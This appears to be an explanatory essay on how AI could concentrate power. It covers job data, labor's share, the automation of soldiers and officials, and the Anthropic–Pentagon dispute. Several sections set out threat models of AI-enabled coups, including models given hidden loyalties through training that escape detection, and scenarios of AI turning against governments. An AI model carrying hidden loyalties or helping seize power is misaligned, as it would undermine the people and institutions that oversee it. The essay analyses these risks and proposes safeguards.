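In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyzed payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers each month. They sorted occupations by how much of the work language models could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three-fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at the companies studied grew by about 6 percent.

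The gap comes from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs. Employers can easily cut staff this way, because people they never hired can't strike or sue.

The drop was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI. Where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. The researchers distinguished these two kinds of use with Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. The pattern matches what Ide and Talamàs predict for basic AI that works alone, and it may explain why beginners did so well in the customer-support study, where the AI could only make suggestions.

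So far, these are measurements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and there are good reasons to be careful:

- Exposed occupations employ more graduates. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 to 9 percentage points. The pandemic may have left young graduates less well prepared. But AI may also be best at what people learn in college, and then the adjustment would hide part of its effect.
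- Exposed occupations were already on a different path. They did unusually well during the pandemic and then fell back. By late 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier position, though, and they have kept falling for more than three years since.
- The gap is much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024, it was about 13 percentage points in the payroll records and 2 in a large census survey, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. The payroll records include too many large firms to represent the whole economy.

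The gap hardly changed when the researchers accounted for higher interest rates and the slump in technology hiring, so neither seems to explain it.

According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, other researchers have found similar effects, beginning in 2022, on the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and the United Kingdom. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that studies using other data and methods have had varied results.

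If AI is responsible for even part of the gap, the effect on power may grow over time. Experienced workers often learned their skills in entry-level jobs. If companies train fewer beginners, the experienced staff they already have will become scarcer and may gain bargaining power. Once those people retire, a company may have nobody left who can do the work without AI or tell when the AI is wrong. It would then depend on its AI supplier as it once depended on its staff.

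### Larger firms and fewer managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. Current data test these predictions only indirectly.

Earlier research cited in the customer-support study found that larger, younger and more productive firms were more likely to adopt AI. Most of that research used data from before ChatGPT, when adopting AI usually meant hiring specialists. Goldfarb points out that 40 percent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024, and that it had spread faster than computers or the internet. But employees can ask a chatbot for help without their company reorganizing its work around agents, and large companies could still be ahead in making that change.

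Agents may spread power most through new companies. Research cited in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* suggests that startups built around AI have smaller, more technical and more senior staffs. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well at developing new products as teams without it. Such people could leave a large company and compete with it, particularly now that software is cheap to write.

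OpenAI's Sam Altman has predicted one-person companies worth a billion dollars. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this as a sign of centralization, and Goldfarb replies that it could equally be radical decentralization. It could be both. The owner of such a company has no employees who might refuse an order, but if thousands of these companies took business from a few corporations, more people would own a successful firm. These companies might still all rent their agents from the same few suppliers.

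The surveys and payroll data described earlier show that companies are cutting managers, but it is unclear how much of this is due to AI. In Ide and Talamàs's model, advanced AI that works alone pushes some experts back into ordinary work, and the remaining experts supervise larger teams. The rise in workers per manager is consistent with this model, but also with ordinary cost-cutting.

### Labor's share of income

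Labor's share is the part of a country's income that employees receive as pay and benefits. Economists were studying its decline before ChatGPT existed, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was the cause.

AI could lower workers' share of national income even without replacing anyone. Suppose national income is $100 and workers get $50. If AI companies and their suppliers earn large profits, national income might rise to $104 and workers' pay to $51. Workers would then earn more, but their share would fall from 50 percent to about 49 percent.

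Some economists expect the share to disappear. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, argues that AI able to do all human work would push wages to zero and leave all economic power with its owners. The mathematics does not establish this. In the paper's first model, the wage is

w = βA(K + K_AGI)^α × L^(β − 1)

where L is the amount of human labor, K is ordinary capital, K_AGI is AI capital, A is productivity, and α and β measure how much capital and labor contribute. The paper says that wages fall to zero as L does. But β is less than 1, so the exponent on L is negative and the formula gives the opposite result, a wage that rises without limit. In a later model wages do fall, because the paper assumes from the start that they shrink exponentially as AI labor grows.

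If an AI agent can do everything a worker can, no employer has a reason to pay the worker more than the agent costs, and that cost could become very low. Stiefenhofer proposes a universal basic income, taxes on AI capital, or public ownership of AI. These could replace lost wages, but they would not replace the ability to strike, which is how employees without savings or shares have usually forced employers and governments to negotiate.

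## AI agents that replace soldiers and officials

Governments depend on soldiers and officials, who can bring a government down by going on strike. Chinese police departments hired fewer people after they bought facial recognition. If AI could also fight, guard buildings and run ministries, a ruler might need the cooperation of only a few people.

Dictators need censors, intelligence analysts, police officers and clerks, any of whom may steal, lie, leak or join a conspiracy. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) points out that the most capable subordinates are often the most dangerous, because a general who wins wars is also well placed to lead a coup. Many dictators have therefore preferred loyal people to competent ones and governed badly as a result. AI could do these jobs competently without posing the same danger to the dictator.

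Officials resist elected leaders too. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026) describes officials who delay, leak and refuse to cooperate as a long-standing protection for democracy. Officials can also use these methods for bad ends. In the 1950s, for example, officials in the American South obstructed court orders to desegregate schools.

### Moscow, August 1991

On August 19, 1991, eight senior Soviet officials announced that they had taken charge of the country. They included the vice president, the defense minister and the head of the KGB security service. They were holding President Mikhail Gorbachev at a vacation house in Crimea, but told the public that he was ill and that the vice president had taken over his duties. Gorbachev had been due to sign a treaty the next day giving the Soviet republics more independence.

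Tanks entered Moscow. Speaking from the Russian parliament building, Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, called the takeover illegal, and a large crowd gathered to protect the building. The plotters planned to storm it, but officers of Alpha, a KGB commando unit, refused. Several army commanders held back, and some tank crews went over to Yeltsin. Three men died in a clash with armored vehicles, but the assault never took place. On August 21 the defense minister ordered the troops out of the city.

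The plotters formally commanded almost every armed person in the country, yet they lost within three days. Refusal was only one reason, as they had also failed to arrest Yeltsin and were slow to give clear orders. Some accounts of refusal come from officers who later had good reason to say they had defended democracy. But the plotters probably hesitated partly because they doubted that the troops would obey.

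Refusing an order is less risky for an officer if others refuse too. In a hypothetical case, ten commanders are ordered to fire on a crowd, and each can see what the others do. One will refuse regardless. Another will refuse once one person has, a third once two have, and so on up to the most obedient, who will refuse only once nine have. All ten therefore refuse, one after another. The table shows what happens if an obedient machine replaces one of them.

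| Commander the machine replaces | Refuse | Obey, including the machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| The one who needs to see nine refusals | 9 | 1 |
| The one who needs to see four refusals | 4 | 6 |
| The one who refuses regardless | 0 | 10 |

Real commanders are less predictable, but the example shows that a ruler might be able to remove the check that soldiers provide by replacing a few of the people most likely to refuse orders, without automating a whole army.

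### How far governments have gone

So far, governments have mostly announced plans. Gunitsky reports that Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Much of that work may consist of routine tasks, such as renewing licenses, that give officials little chance to restrain a ruler.

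Broadcasting is a clearer example of replacing people who might refuse. The head of RT, a Russian state network, has said that some of its anchors are AI-generated, and was pleased that they need no salary and can't get arrested. They also can't protest the way Marina Ovsyannikova did when she walked onto a Russian news broadcast with an anti-war sign soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

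AI can also monitor the officials who remain. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement or nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019, under pressure from the bureaucrats being monitored. Catching corrupt officials is good for the public, but a government could use similar software to find disloyal ones.

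Armed forces are still reorganizing around autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026) reports that the US military wants a new command, which will unite its drone efforts, to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Drones that fight abroad do not replace the troops a government would need to occupy its own capital. But if one person can direct many drones, fewer people can refuse an order to attack.

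### Three ways to stage a coup with AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who work with the research organization Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three dangers.

| Danger | What it requires | Main safeguards they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Systems openly loyal to one leader | AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials, and a leader with authority to decide whom it obeys | Rules that official AI must follow the law and not serve one person's interests |
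| Hidden loyalties | Someone who can shape a model's training without detection, and an army or government that then relies on the model | Independent audits, strong internal security and critical systems from several suppliers |
| Exclusive access | AI far better than anyone else's at tasks such as strategy, hacking or weapons design, under the control of a few people | Sharing capabilities with several parties, and outside oversight of the leading projects |

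A head of government is best placed to create openly loyal systems because they already command the army and the civil service. Others could see this happening, so a legislature or court would have a chance to stop it. The danger of hidden loyalties comes mainly from people inside an AI company. These loyalties could be harder to stop because an army might test a system, find nothing wrong and deploy it widely.

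A small group with exclusive access to better AI could take over without replacing soldiers, by using the AI to outmaneuver its opponents until it was strong enough. Some exclusive access may already exist, since Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. That doesn't show that anyone at either company plans to misuse them.

The safeguards can conflict. Giving everyone the strongest model would end exclusive access, but it would also help criminals hack into hospitals. Davidson and colleagues therefore favor sharing it with several parties that can check one another, such as different branches of government and outside evaluators. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly proposes spreading data centers and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries.

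All three dangers depend on AI that is better than people at much of the relevant work and reliably does what its controllers want. A conspirator could not rely on an AI army that sometimes misunderstood orders, even if it was loyal.

### When a state no longer needs taxpayers

People could also lose power without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function. Voting and consumer choice give people explicit control, but their labor also gives them influence. As AI replaces that labor, governments and firms have less reason to keep people healthy, educated and content. Those that keep people in their jobs may lose out to competitors that don't, so people could lose power even if nobody intends it.

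One version of the argument concerns government revenue. A state funded by taxes on workers collects more when it builds schools and roads, because people then earn more. If its revenue came from AI instead, spending on its citizens would bring in much less. Supporters call this problem the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that many economists see in countries rich in oil or minerals.

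Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on people's pay and purchases. If half the country goes on strike for a month and those taxes fall in proportion, the government loses about $3.3 billion. If AI instead generates $80 billion of the revenue and people only $20 billion, the same strike costs the government about $0.8 billion, so it can hold out four times as long for the same loss.

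Labor's falling share of income could push countries in this direction, but most are far from it. Corporate taxes of all kinds supplied about 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil has supplied about three-quarters of government revenue in Saudi Arabia.

### Does oil make countries less democratic?

If the analogy is right, countries should become less democratic as they come to rely more on oil. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic than others. But Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before anyone found oil there, so comparing it with a democracy like Denmark can't show how oil changed its government.

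Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, instead followed countries over long periods, some since the nineteenth century. They examined whether each country became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals, and compared this with what might have happened without those resources. They found no such effect over the long run. Where they did find a relationship, more resources tended to go with more democracy.

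Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil's effect on democracy had changed during the long period studied. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil. Many governments then nationalized their oil industries and began to receive far more of the money. When Andersen and Ross estimated the effect separately for the years before and after that change, they found that oil had hindered democracy in the later period.

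If they are right, it matters who receives the profits from AI. A government that owned the AI industry would resemble an oil state after nationalization. If private companies kept most of the profits, they might gain more power than the government, and the government would still depend on other taxpayers.

Oil countries also differ greatly in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar oil and gas income per person between 1995 and 2014, just over $8,000 a year, and each had been under one ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and it has saved much of the income in a public fund.

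Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute much of the generosity of oil-rich states such as Oman to early threats of revolt, which gave rulers a reason to buy support with public services. Oil revenue replaced taxes, but rulers still needed soldiers and police, so they still had to worry about rebellion. AI might replace taxpayers, soldiers and police, and a ruler who was safe from revolt would have less reason to provide those services.

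The evidence on oil therefore doesn't establish that AI revenue would weaken democracy, and it can't show what would happen if a ruler needed neither taxpayers nor soldiers. It does suggest that strong institutions help most if they exist before the revenue begins.

### How likely is extreme concentration?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay for Forethought's newsletter, estimates a roughly 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate is conditional on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arriving this century and reliably doing what its controllers intend.

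Without those assumptions, the chance of reaching this outcome by the same routes is lower. For example, someone who thinks superintelligence has a 70 percent chance of arriving, and a 50 percent chance of being reliable if it does, would estimate the chance of this outcome at 0.7 × 0.5 × 23 percent, or about 8 percent. This estimate leaves out the other dangers that unreliable superintelligence would bring.

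More than half of the 23 percent comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes through company leaders add up to only about 8 percent, mainly because a company would have to overcome its own government, which could see the danger and has the means to stop it.

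The numbers are largely one person's judgment. They combine direct guesses with the results of a simple model whose inputs were also guesses, and the ranges are wide. There are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. The estimates are most useful for comparing the routes. At least some evidence supports the claim that governments can restrain AI companies.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic tried to limit what the US military could do with its AI. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute, drawing on the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still banned using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told officials to write "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts.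 He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26.

On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. The exclusion also covers contractors' work on those systems, so Anthropic can lose business with other companies.

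The courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion two to one, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority accepted the Pentagon's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

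On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The exclusion was still in force in mid-November.

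Anthropic and the Pentagon each have a serious argument about power. Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses that could make a government less dependent on soldiers and informers. Allowing "any lawful use" gives residents little protection where the law is permissive, and judges still disagree about whether police need a warrant to search records of someone's movements over a month. But a democracy also has reason not to let a company's executives decide what its armed forces may do. The Pentagon's worry that a supplier can alter its model resembles Davidson and colleagues' worry about hidden loyalties, although Anthropic had stated its conditions openly.

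Unlike a soldier, a company can deny an army every copy of its model at once, and it can do so by contract before anyone gives a dangerous order. But the Alpha officers were hard to replace in a single night, while the Pentagon had months to switch to a competitor with fewer conditions or to an open-weight model. Anthropic's refusal would have restrained the Pentagon more if the other leading suppliers had insisted on the same limits.

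### Rivals with AI of their own

A small group would find it harder to take over if its opponents had equally good AI. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another. But a lead of a few months could become more valuable if AI speeds up AI research. If progress became ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at the old pace.

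Rivalry between countries may not protect residents from their own government. China's AI does not protect Americans from the US government, and the same is true in reverse. Cotra expects every military to depend eventually on AI to defend against other countries' AI-run militaries. Rivalry could therefore speed up the replacement of soldiers, because a government that kept people in charge so that they could refuse orders might fear losing a war.

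Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing military power is much harder than many people suggest. Steckler writes about AI that turns against governments, but the point also applies to a company leader who has no army. It applies less to a president who already commands one, which is another reason to take the routes through heads of government more seriously.

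### Courts, bureaucrats and engineers

Institutions can also adapt. Chinese bureaucrats weakened a system that was monitoring them, and American courts have examined the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. But the bureaucrats had influence because the government still needed them. If AI had already replaced them, they would have had little to bargain with.

Courts may also be too slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while people would still think and hold meetings at their usual speed. More than six months passed between the order to remove Anthropic's products and the appeals court's ruling. At ten times the present pace, AI would advance as much in that time as it now does in more than five years.

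A ruler who automates the state also comes to depend on the people who run the machines. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier call these people "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes chose their successors. Engineers could delay a warning about a rebellion or make a recognition system fail at a critical moment, and the ruler might not understand the technology well enough to notice.

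Russia already treats such people carefully. When computer specialists began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government gave tech workers deferments from military service, subsidized their mortgages, and exempted their employers from taxes.

Many rulers will also depend on foreign suppliers. OpenAI and Oracle will operate a giant data center in Abu Dhabi that is central to the Emirates' AI plans. American companies must obey American law, and the export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to shut off its two most advanced models for every customer until the end of the month. A ruler could avoid such a cutoff by running an open-weight model on chips bought in advance, but would still need engineers.

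This dependence on a few engineers limits a ruler but gives little power back to the public. Thousands of soldiers have relatives in the crowds they might have to shoot at, while a few well-paid engineers may care more about their own position and could sell their help to another would-be dictator. AI may eventually take over the engineers' work too, since it already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

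### Building machines that refuse

A government could build AI officials and soldiers that refuse unlawful orders instead of relying on engineers. In the example of the ten commanders, a machine that visibly refused could replace the person who refuses regardless, and the other nine would follow. The machine might be more dependable than a human officer in this respect because it would not fear prison or want a promotion.

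The hard part is deciding what is lawful. In August 1991 the plotters against Gorbachev said that he was ill and that the vice president had lawfully taken over, rather than telling their troops to overthrow him. A machine instructed to obey the lawful head of state would have had to work out that this was untrue while state television was repeating it and Gorbachev could not contact the outside world. The law itself may also permit the abuse if a ruler controls the legislature.

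A machine that refused orders too readily would also be dangerous. It might ignore a legitimate order to defend the country because it misread the situation or an enemy fed it false reports. Designers could let it pause and ask a court or a second official to confirm unusual orders, much as some governments require two people to authorize the use of the most dangerous weapons. This would help most with orders that can wait a few hours, such as an order to dissolve a parliament or arrest its members.

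Whoever can retrain an AI agent can also remove its ability to refuse orders. This safeguard therefore needs protection from the leader it is meant to restrain, such as a rule that no change to the agent takes effect until the legislature and independent inspectors have both approved it. A government would have to adopt that rule while it still depended on people who could insist on it.
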